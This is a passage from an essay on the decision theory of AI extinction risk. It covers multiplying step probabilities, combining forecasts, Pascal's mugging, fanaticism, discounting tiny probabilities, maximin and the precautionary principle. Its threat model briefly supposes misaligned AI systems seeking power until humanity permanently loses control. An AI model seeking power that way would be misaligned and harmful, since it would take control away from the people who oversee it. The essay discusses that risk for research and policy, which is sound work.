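3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
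4. Some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways.
5. Their efforts grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying all six gives the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's own figures came to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gives every step 80% gets 0.8⁶, or 26%, and at 60% each the result is about 5%.

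The number of steps also matters. If someone divides each of Carlsmith's steps in two and again gives every step 80%, the result drops from 26% to 7%, although nothing about the world has changed. To keep the original answer, they would have to raise each of the twelve probabilities to about 89%. It is easy to raise them too little, because each small step still seems to deserve some doubt.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start with four ways humanity might survive AI and multiply the probabilities that each one fails. Scientists might be unable to make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Societies might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy us, or people might always detect and stop the dangerous ones. If each way has a 90% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have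 failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%.

Doubting every step in Carlsmith's argument leads to a low estimate of the risk, but doubting every survival story leads to a high one. Someone who has no idea and answers 50% to every question gets a risk of 1.6% from Carlsmith's six steps and 6% from the four survival stories. If they instead list four independent ways AI could destroy humanity and give each a 50% chance, they get 94%.

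The models can also leave out some risks. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that a survival story may not make humanity safe. Some catastrophes might build up gradually, as the use of AI makes economies, governments and armies more fragile, until a shock brings them down together. She compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen without any bank planning it. A limit on how powerful AI systems can become would not rule out such a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a world saved by one of the four stories still has a 10% chance of ending this way. If each story has a 50% chance of failing, the total risk rises from about 6% to about 16%.

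Dividing the problem into steps still helps two people with different overall estimates find the step on which they disagree, even though the estimates depend on their judgment.

### How to combine different estimates

Suppose three estimates of the risk are 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Their ordinary average is 20%. Another method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

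∛(0.001 × 0.111 × 1) ≈ 0.048.

This converts back to a probability of 0.048/1.048, or about 4.6%. The ordinary average depends mainly on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to low ones. If the lowest estimate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.5%.

The right method depends on what the numbers represent. Suppose one person thinks three theories about AI are equally likely. The risk is 0.1% if the first theory is true, 10% if the second is true and 50% if the third is true. Imagine 3,000 worlds, with 1,000 for each theory. A catastrophe occurs in 1 world in the first group, 100 in the second and 500 in the third, for a total of 601 worlds, or about 20%. An expected-value calculation requires this average, weighted by how likely each theory is, because the expected loss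 is the total loss across all the worlds divided by the number of worlds. A figure of 4.6% would leave out more than three-quarters of the catastrophes.

Combining three people's opinions is different, because each person has already weighed the theories. An advantage of taking the geometric mean of their odds is that they can update before or after combining and get the same result. If all three learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too. The order matters with the ordinary average, which gives 28% if they update first and 33% if they average first. But with the geometric mean, a single person who is certain that the risk is zero brings the combined estimate to zero. Whichever method people use, they get a single probability that they can use to calculate expected value.

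In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates treats the probabilities of the steps toward catastrophe as uncertain over a wide range. He arrives at a best estimate of 1.6% and argues that "means are misleading" because the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

A low typical risk and a higher average risk can both be correct. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%, independently of the others. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the overall risk is 2% or less. But a few combinations carry a very high risk, which raises the average to 4.7%, the figure used for expected value. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, its author agreed that there is a reasonable argument for using simple averages.

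The estimate also depends heavily on whether the six steps are independent. If the same unknown fact about AI makes all six probabilities either 90% or 30%, with equal chance, the average risk is 27%, almost six times as high as when the steps are independent. Each step still has an average probability of 60%, so asking people about one step at a time would not reveal the dependence.

Shendruk objects that combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Combining estimates does not add evidence, and if the forecasters share a bias, the combined estimate will have it too. But a decision-maker who takes several theories seriously still has to weigh them somehow.

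That person ultimately needs to know the effect of a policy, and averaging p(doom) first can distort the estimate. Suppose a safety program would halve the risk if the 10% theory is true but do nothing under the other two. The program lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in a third of cases, so the average reduction is 1.7 points. Multiplying the average risk (20%) by the average relative reduction (one-sixth) gives 3.3 points, twice the correct figure.

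### Whether anyone can do without a number

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. He regarded extinction as one distant possibility among many and favored going ahead with AI. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that everything will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. He replied that if astronomers saw an alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax.

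Alexander's reply defeats the argument from ignorance, but Cowen had other reasons for going ahead with AI, including the risk that China would take the lead. Those reasons also depend on predictions. If nobody can foresee the effects of building AI, it is hard to be confident about the effects of letting a rival build it first.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy in its simple form, since they do not conclude that the risk is low. But they do write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented that this claim needs the kind of knowledge they say no one has, which seems right. Their argument about unreliable probabilities is a reason to be suspicious of both estimates of extinction risk and predictions about how restrictions would change it.

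A further reply is that decision-makers who refuse to give a probability still act on an implied one, without stating or defending it. Suppose a government accepts Shulman and Thornley's valuation but refuses to spend $10 billion on AI safety only because p(doom) is unreliable. It is acting as if the money had less than a one in 50,000 chance, their break-even figure, of preventing a global catastrophe.

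However, the implied number is only an upper bound on what one program would achieve, so it does not show what the government thinks about total risk. Governments can also refuse for reasons unrelated to probability. Courts acquit people who are probably guilty when the evidence falls short of the required standard, and Narayanan and Kapoor want a similar standard before a state restricts people's freedom. But the courts' standard reflects a view that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. For AI, failing to act might be the worse mistake. Anyone setting the standard has to compare the two mistakes, which again requires some idea of how likely each is.

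Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* in August 2024. She argued that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Her argument is a strong case for putting numbers on events that people can later check, but it gives less support to estimates of extinction.

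### What the skeptics would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would use forecasts for nearer and more measurable things, such as performance on realistic tasks, effects on jobs or military spending on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute already collects forecasts like these. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Researchers will soon be able to check which group was closest. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts did, but here they expected faster progress, so a low p(doom) need not come from expecting AI to improve slowly.

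Smaller disasters can also provide evidence. The AI systems that Harford describes forecast both catastrophes and smaller losses, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People will be able to compare the forecasts of smaller losses with what happens, and the results might help them judge larger risks. But the results would be little help in judging the risk from a system that causes no trouble until it is powerful enough to win.

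Harford would put more effort into describing what could happen. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked what kinds of machines people would use. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped the company anticipate laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government with an accurate p(doom) would not know whether to prepare for engineered viruses, attacks on power grids or a gradual loss of control over its own institutions. Central banks test whether banks could withstand a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests that governments could put this kind of thinking into practice by developing similar tests for other systems that come to depend on AI.

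Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They and the *AI 2027* team endorsed independent audits and whistleblower protections, which meet this standard because they would also expose fraud and ordinary safety failures. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about restrictions asked that policies also be helpful if the risk is high.

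Some policies pass both tests but are not enough. In this invented example, extinction is a loss of 1,000 units. Audits cut the risk by a hundredth, and their other benefits exceed their costs by 0.5 units. A long halt to AI development halves the risk but forgoes benefits worth 20 units. The table gives the net value of each policy.

| Risk without either policy | Audits | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
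| 0.1% | +0.5 | −19.5 |
| 1% | +0.6 | −15 |
| 10% | +1.5 | +30 |
| 50% | +5.5 | +230 |

Audits are worthwhile at every level of risk, but if the risk is above about 4%, a government that chooses them because they are safe across the whole range passes up a better option. A commenter on Hanania's post thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is true of audits but not, in this example, of the halt, which loses 10 units at 2% and gains 65 at 17%. It would also be true of the halt if the loss from extinction were ten times larger.

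AI researchers disagree about choices with bigger trade-offs, such as how fast to develop AI. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, Portfolio reports. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap may not mean that researchers changed their minds.

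Governments can adopt audits, incident reporting and stress tests without settling on a probability of extinction. They can also prepare for a halt to AI development, for instance by working out how to verify one. This lets them wait for more evidence before deciding whether to impose a costly halt, but it helps only if some of that evidence arrives before the danger does.

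## Whether the argument is a form of Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence even if they think it unlikely. If God exists, believers gain an eternity in heaven, and an infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. Worldly pleasures are finite, so faith has the higher expected value. Critics say the argument for preventing extinction by AI works the same way, with a vast future in place of heaven.

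A familiar objection to the wager is that it supports too many conclusions. A god might punish believers forever, or reward only the followers of some other religion, and each possibility also carries an infinite payoff. Expected value cannot rank options whose payoffs are all infinite. A later puzzle suggests that expected value may be unreliable even when every payoff is finite.

### Pascal's mugging

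Eliezer Yudkowsky named the puzzle in 2007, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times what the wallet holds, but Pascal still refuses because he thinks the man is far less likely to produce that much than 100 livres.

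The mugger next claims to have magical powers. Pascal's utility has no upper limit, since he values each extra happy day as much as the last. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

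Baumann (2009) reduces the mugger's trick to a simple game. One player names a probability, 1/n, and the other then names a prize, m, larger than n. The expected prize, m/n, is always more than 1, so the second player always wins. Pascal was safe as long as he lowered the probability when the promise grew, because if the chance of receiving m days is never more than 1/m, no promise is worth more than one day in expectation. He lost when he gave every promise the same probability. But it is hard to see how he could have avoided this, because a mugger with unlimited powers could provide 1,000 quadrillion days as easily as 10 quadrillion.

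Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with extinction risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague. The stranger says the brewery's vaccine laboratory is £2 short on its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint would save humanity. The descendant gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story a one in a million chance, which makes the combined probability one in a quadrillion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the pint saves an expected ten lives. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That reduces the expected benefit to 0.1 lives, which is still about 2,000 days of life for the price of a beer (Balfour's mugger gives the figure as 200 days).

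The mugger adds that every choice slightly changes the risk of extinction. If the descendant drives to one grocery shop, he might crash into an envoy who is about to sign a peace treaty. He can invent a similar story about the other shop, but the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. If he maximizes expected value, he must therefore choose between the shops by their expected effect on human survival.

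### Total risk and one person's effect

The journalist Dylan Matthews compared work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging after attending a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. People there had told him that reducing the risk was worthwhile however small the chance of success. He doubted that anyone could tell whether that chance was 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻⁵⁰. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that he gave reasons to be uncertain about AI, but no reason to think the chance was anywhere near that small.

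A 1% or 10% chance of extinction is not tiny. People insure their homes against fire, and they wear seat belts even though an American's chance of dying in a car accident over ten years is only about one in 1,000. But the 1% and 10% figures are for the total risk, and a decision depends on how much one action changes that risk.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 5%, a national policy would cut it to 4%, and one donor supplies a millionth of the effort behind the policy. If every part of the effort contributes equally, the donor has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction.

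| | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole risk | 1 in 20 | 410 million |
| National policy | 1 in 100 | 82 million |
| One donor | 1 in 100 million | 82 |

The case for the donation, unlike the case for the policy, depends on a tiny probability, but so does the case for political campaigning. The response to Matthews quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. The donor's chance is 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the lower figure. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* also finds no fundamental difference between the case for causes like the donor's and the case for voting.

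However, past elections show how often the result is close, and a volunteer knows that an extra vote helps the candidate who receives it, while no comparable record shows what a donation does to extinction risk. A commenter on the response to Matthews thought that current donations might do almost nothing, and that AI safety research might even bring the danger closer. Donating may also be like voting in a state where one party always wins, since more money for a treaty campaign changes nothing if the treaty is certain to pass or fail.

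The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe is extinction, the spending would save an expected 82,000 of the people alive today, at about $12,000 each. Even if the US government counted only American lives, it would pay about $300,000 for each one, far less than the $11.8 million per life it is willing to spend on road safety.

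A donor has cheaper ways to save lives. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites an estimate that a charity distributing malaria bednets prevents a young child's death for about $3,700. A donor who counts only living people, and takes the figure from Greaves and MacAskill at face value, should buy bednets, even though the government should fund AI safety. To prefer AI safety, the donor must either think money spent on it is more effective than that figure implies or count future people.

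### Where a "nontrivial" probability comes from

If Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, the donor's one in 100 million chance is worth 100 million lives instead of 82. This assumes humanity would survive long enough for those people to exist, which requires something like the time of perils hypothesis. Chappell argues that the hypothesis need not be likely, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high.

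Thorstad calls this kind of reply the nontrivial probability gambit in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He compares it to the wager's problem of many gods. Anyone can invent a "time of carols" in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, but he would give that less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must be very improbable, because they contradict one another. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that produces astronomical values, combines several such claims. Risk must be high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad thinks that anyone who gives this combination a 1% chance needs to argue for that figure.

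Chappell replied that his point was about how expected value works. Thorstad's earlier paper had called the hypothesis "probably false", which is not enough to defeat an argument that needs only a small probability. He also denied that either side's starting probabilities should be the default. Another commenter pointed out that people want to avoid extinction and will keep trying to, whereas no one has much reason to aim for endless carols. That is a good reason to consider the time of perils far more probable than the time of carols, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 1% rather than one in 10,000.

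Thorstad also argues that each use of the gambit makes the next one less effective. The donor starts with 100 million expected future lives. Each further claim that has a 1% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, divides that number by 100. After four such claims, one expected life is left. The 82 expected lives among people alive today do not shrink, because they don't depend on the far future.

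Someone who starts from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² lives could allow for 22 such claims. But the evidence for that figure is much weaker than the evidence for the number of people alive today. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that even a one in a trillion chance of much faster population growth would raise the expected number of future people well above 10⁵². Here the argument does resemble Pascal's mugging, because a large enough number of future people can outweigh any doubt.

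### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Philosophers call the underlying principle fanaticism. It holds that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a gamble offering it at that probability is better than the guaranteed good. Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this principle.

Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Most people would save the life. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for instance, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

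In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show what it would take to avoid fanaticism. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives a hundred years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of getting it. But after 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

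There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept all the trades, which is fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.
- Refuse one of them, however large the prize, to avoid a tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity.
- Deny that a series of improvements must lead to something better, which means giving up transitivity.

An obvious problem with the third response is that someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but prefers the first ticket to the last, could make every trade, pay to get the first ticket back, and start again.

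Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains another argument for fanaticism, which does not assume that people should maximize expected value. In a small version, you can either create one happy life for certain or take a one in four chance of creating five. A distant planet, which you cannot affect, will have zero, one, two or three happy lives, each equally likely. Your gamble succeeds only if the planet has none.

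| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives on the planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the certain life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the gamble | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Counting the lives on a planet you cannot affect, the gamble gives equal chances of a total of 1, 2, 3 or 5 lives, while the option of one certain life gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the gamble is clearly better. If that planet is irrelevant to your choice, the gamble must also be better when the planet is left out. With a million cases instead of four, the same reasoning favors a one in a million chance of 1,000,001 lives over one certain life. People who reject fanaticism must therefore let remote events influence their decisions. Wilkinson argues that these could include events in ancient Egypt.

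But fanaticism also has serious problems. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and creates two happy lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic who maximizes expected value would give up any actual result, however good, to play again. Kosonen uses games like this to show that the principles behind the planet argument contradict each other when they are applied to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes.

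Fanaticism also supports Pascal's original wager. A fanatic would give up any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize, and the same chance of an infinite prize must be at least as attractive. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would abandon the calculation at this point. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that people can reasonably do without it. This is an honest response to the paradox, but it leaves open which values are too large to calculate with.

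### Limiting how good an outcome can be

Setting an upper limit on utility stops the devil's trades, because at some point living ten times as many years adds almost no utility. It also makes people extremely cautious about small losses. Suppose ten billion happy years is very close to the limit. One coin toss gives you those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A person with this limit might choose the first, giving up a chance of a far longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

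The value of helping people on Earth would also depend on how well things are going elsewhere. If distant galaxies already contained enough happy lives to bring the universe close to the limit on value, ending poverty here or preventing human extinction would add almost nothing. A limit also doesn't rule out every strange bet on an unlikely possibility. In a near-perfect society, a small benefit that arrives only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true could be worth more than a benefit to everyone alive.

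A limit on the value of the future reduces the value of preventing extinction without making it small. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 times as much as the lives of everyone alive today. The national policy is then worth 8.2 billion lives and the donation 8,200. Both figures are large, but they no longer rise when someone imagines a bigger future. The limit prevents a mugger from demanding more by promising more, but it does not stop every mugging, since Balfour's one in a quadrillion chance would still be worth about three weeks of life.

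Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad an outcome can be even harder to defend than a limit on how good it can be, because additional years of suffering do not seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Someone who worries that AI could cause enormous suffering therefore has less reason to think that a limit would reduce the stakes.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid the problem is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends this approach, which he calls Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Its supporters have proposed very different thresholds. Reflective Altruism lists about 1 in 100,000 from Condorcet, 1 in 1 million from Borel and 1 in 2 quadrillion from Monton.

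| | Chance of success | Condorcet | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National policy | 1 in 100 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion for AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Borderline | Counts | Counts |
| One donor | 1 in 100 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Balfour's mugger | 1 in a quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

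None of these thresholds is low enough to include the donor's probability and high enough to exclude both muggers'. A threshold between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a quadrillion would be, but choosing it for that reason would assume that the donor's case differs from the muggers', which is the point in dispute.

The method also depends on how finely people describe outcomes. Ten more years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring all of them would make the ten years worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, creating one life with a probability just above the threshold would count as better than creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), Pietro Cibinel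 argues that any rule for deciding which unlikely outcomes to keep either leads back to fanatical verdicts or has some other serious drawback.

Ignoring small chances also causes a problem when many people each contribute a little. If all million donors ignore their one in 100 million chance, none of them gives, and the country loses a policy that would have cut the risk by one percentage point. They could avoid this by considering the combined effect of their donations. The same reasoning would not justify buying the mugger a pint, because a million people buying pints in response to a million separate stories would together have only about a one in a billion chance of saving humanity.

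Greaves and MacAskill note that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, even though the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is only about one in a million. Over 500,000 miles, the risk rises to about one in 1,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees about seat belts but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. The objection applies to a donor acting alone, but only weakly to a government choosing a policy with a 1 in 100 chance of success.

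### Which arguments for precaution remain

None of these responses defeats the case for the national policy when that case counts only living people. It does not rely on astronomical value, and the policy's chance of success is well above all three thresholds. A limit on utility would defeat the case only if the limit were so low that the deaths of 8.2 billion people hardly mattered. Giving up transitivity does not affect it, because it compares the policy directly with doing nothing. The case could still fail for ordinary reasons, for example if the policy cost too much or did not lower the risk.

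The claim that extinction risk outweighs almost everything else is much less secure. An upper limit on utility rules out the astronomical values it relies on. Ignoring small probabilities weakens it whenever those values depend on a series of unlikely claims. If a vast future depends on four claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, the national policy has a one in 10 billion chance of securing it, which Condorcet and Borel would ignore. The donor's chance is one in 10 quadrillion, the same chance that Pascal gave the mugger, and even Monton would ignore it.

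## Decision rules that lean toward the worst or the best case

People can also reject expected value when the probabilities are not tiny, and give extra weight to the worst or the best outcome. Several rules that do this use no probabilities, so they appeal to people who think nobody can estimate the risk from AI.

In this invented example, AI is either benign or dangerous, and society has three options. Building now brings the greatest benefits if AI is benign and extinction if it is dangerous. Delaying gives up some of the benefits, but if AI is dangerous, people find out after it has done serious harm but before it kills everyone. Never building leads to the same modest future either way.

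| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 85 | 20 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 |

### Choosing without probabilities

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcomes are 0, 20 and 40, so someone who follows maximin never builds. Maximax means choosing the option with the best possible outcome, so someone who follows it builds now.

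Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest. If AI is benign, delaying falls 15 short of building now, and never building falls 60 short. If AI is dangerous, building now falls 40 short of never building, and delaying falls 20 short. The largest possible regret is 40 for building now, 20 for delaying and 60 for never building, so delaying is best under this rule.

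The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that puts a weight a on an option's best outcome and 1 − a on its worst. Building then scores 100a, delaying 20 + 65a, and never building 40. The highest-scoring option is never building if a is below 0.31, delaying if a is between 0.31 and 0.57, and building if a is above 0.57.

Someone who maximizes expected value should build if the chance of danger is below 43%, delay if it is between 43% and 69%, and never build if it is above 69%. These thresholds mirror Hurwicz's, because with only two possible states a weight of 0.3 on the best case has the same effect as a 70% chance of danger. Two people could therefore both refuse to build, one because she thinks AI is 70% likely to be dangerous, and the other because he uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.3, even though he thinks danger is only 5% likely. Good evidence that the chance is 5%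 would change the first person's choice but not the second's.

Few people defend maximax as a general rule, but it is sensible for people with nothing to lose. If the worst outcome of every treatment is that the patient dies soon, only the best outcomes matter to the choice. Bostrom's comparison of AI to surgery on a dying patient is appealing partly for this reason, although his models use expected values.

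Minimax regret may suit officials who expect to answer for their decisions in hindsight, but adding an option that nobody takes can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash program with a payoff of 130 if AI is benign and −10 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets become 40 for building now, 45 for delaying, 90 for never building and 50 for the crash program. Under this rule, society should now build instead of delaying, although the payoffs of both have not changed.

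Maximin has the most serious defenders, but it ignores probability. Someone who follows it refuses to build AI even if the chance of danger is one in a billion, as long as danger is a listed possibility. Its users must therefore decide which possibilities are too remote to list, and anyone who ignores small probabilities faces the same difficulty.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known argument for focusing on the worst case comes from environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 conference at Wingspread went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

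In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) distinguishes a weak version of the precautionary principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under the strong version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act, and people must take serious steps to prevent any serious harm they cannot rule out.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He took its conditions from John Rawls, who had argued that maximin makes sense in special circumstances:

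- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee.
- The other options have worst cases they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Jeroen Hopster writes that everyone who works on the principle agrees that precaution is not a response to far-fetched fantasies. Others doubt that any single principle is enough. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's judgments about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong.

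Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Whether AI meets the condition about probabilities depends on how reliable the published estimates are, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are very unreliable and oppose restrictions based on them. But under Gardiner's principle, the lack of reliable probabilities is part of the case for precaution. Skeptics who want to resist that case must deny that one of the other conditions is met or that the threat is realistic.

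The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the table, never building guarantees 40 units, but a successful delay would add another 45. If AI could cure aging, someone who expects to die in ten years has good reason to care about those 45 units. Gardiner's principle therefore supports precautions that preserve most of the benefits more clearly than it supports a permanent ban. Someone who thinks a world without advanced AI would be good enough could still accept the ban.

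### Whether precaution condemns every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions create risks too, so a principle that forbids risking serious harm can forbid every option, including inaction. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, applies this objection to AI. Holding AI back could prevent it from contributing to vaccines and other medical advances, and the project thinks nobody can currently judge whether those losses would be worse than the harm from going ahead. Sunstein also suspects the principle appeals to people because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and trust whatever seems natural.

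The objection applies to the example if a world without AI might suffer a pandemic that AI would have stopped, lowering the worst outcome of never building from 40 to 10. Anyone who forbids every option with a terrible worst case must then forbid all three. Maximin still selects an option because it compares the worst cases, but it now selects delaying instead of never building.

Defenders can reply that the Rio version survives because it removes only one excuse for doing nothing and asks only for cost-effective measures, and that Gardiner's survives because it does not apply to every possible harm. Both replies make the principle less demanding. To justify a halt to AI development, its supporters would still have to compare the worst outcomes of halting with those of going ahead.

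In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin, the rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but he allows exceptions, including some cases of deep uncertainty, in which no single set of probabilities is well supported. The hard cases are those in which avoiding the worst outcome also means giving up enormous gains, as it might with AI. He has not settled these cases, and in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

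Vredenburgh raises a different problem, which is deciding which choices to judge together. Suppose a regulator forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and companies release 100 AI systems that each carry a 0.1% chance. Each release passes on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%, so a regulator judging the whole series should stop them. The principle does not specify whether to judge each release or the whole series, and the regulator cannot look for a policy that both approaches support because they conflict. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge one system at a time, given how they have handled climate change.

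A partial solution is to drop the threshold. If the 0.1 percentage points of risk from each release must be justified separately, the hundredth release has to pass the same test as the first. That requires a probability of extinction for each release and a value for extinction, which many supporters of precaution hoped to do without. Nassim Taleb's version of the precautionary principle avoids some of this by applying only to risks of irreversible ruin.

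### Buchak's middle way

Lara Buchak's theory keeps probabilities but lets people weight them. She thinks a rational person has to balance prudence, making sure that things do not go too badly, against venturesomeness, keeping a chance that they go very well. In her view, neither maximin nor expected value models that balance well, because maximin leaves no room for venturesomeness and expected value weights outcomes in exact proportion to their probabilities, which rationality does not require.

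In risk-weighted expected utility, you rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. You start with the worst and add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as u₂. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, so the worst outcomes have more influence. If r(p) = √p, uncertain improvements count for more, so the best outcomes have more influence.

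Suppose the chance of danger is 30%, so the chance of a good outcome is 70%. With r(p) = p², that 70% receives a weight of 0.49:

- Build now: 0 + 0.49 × 100 = 49
- Delay: 20 + 0.49 × 65 = 51.85
- Never build: 40

Delay is best. Ordinary expected value gives 70 for building and 65.5 for delaying, so someone who maximizes it should build.

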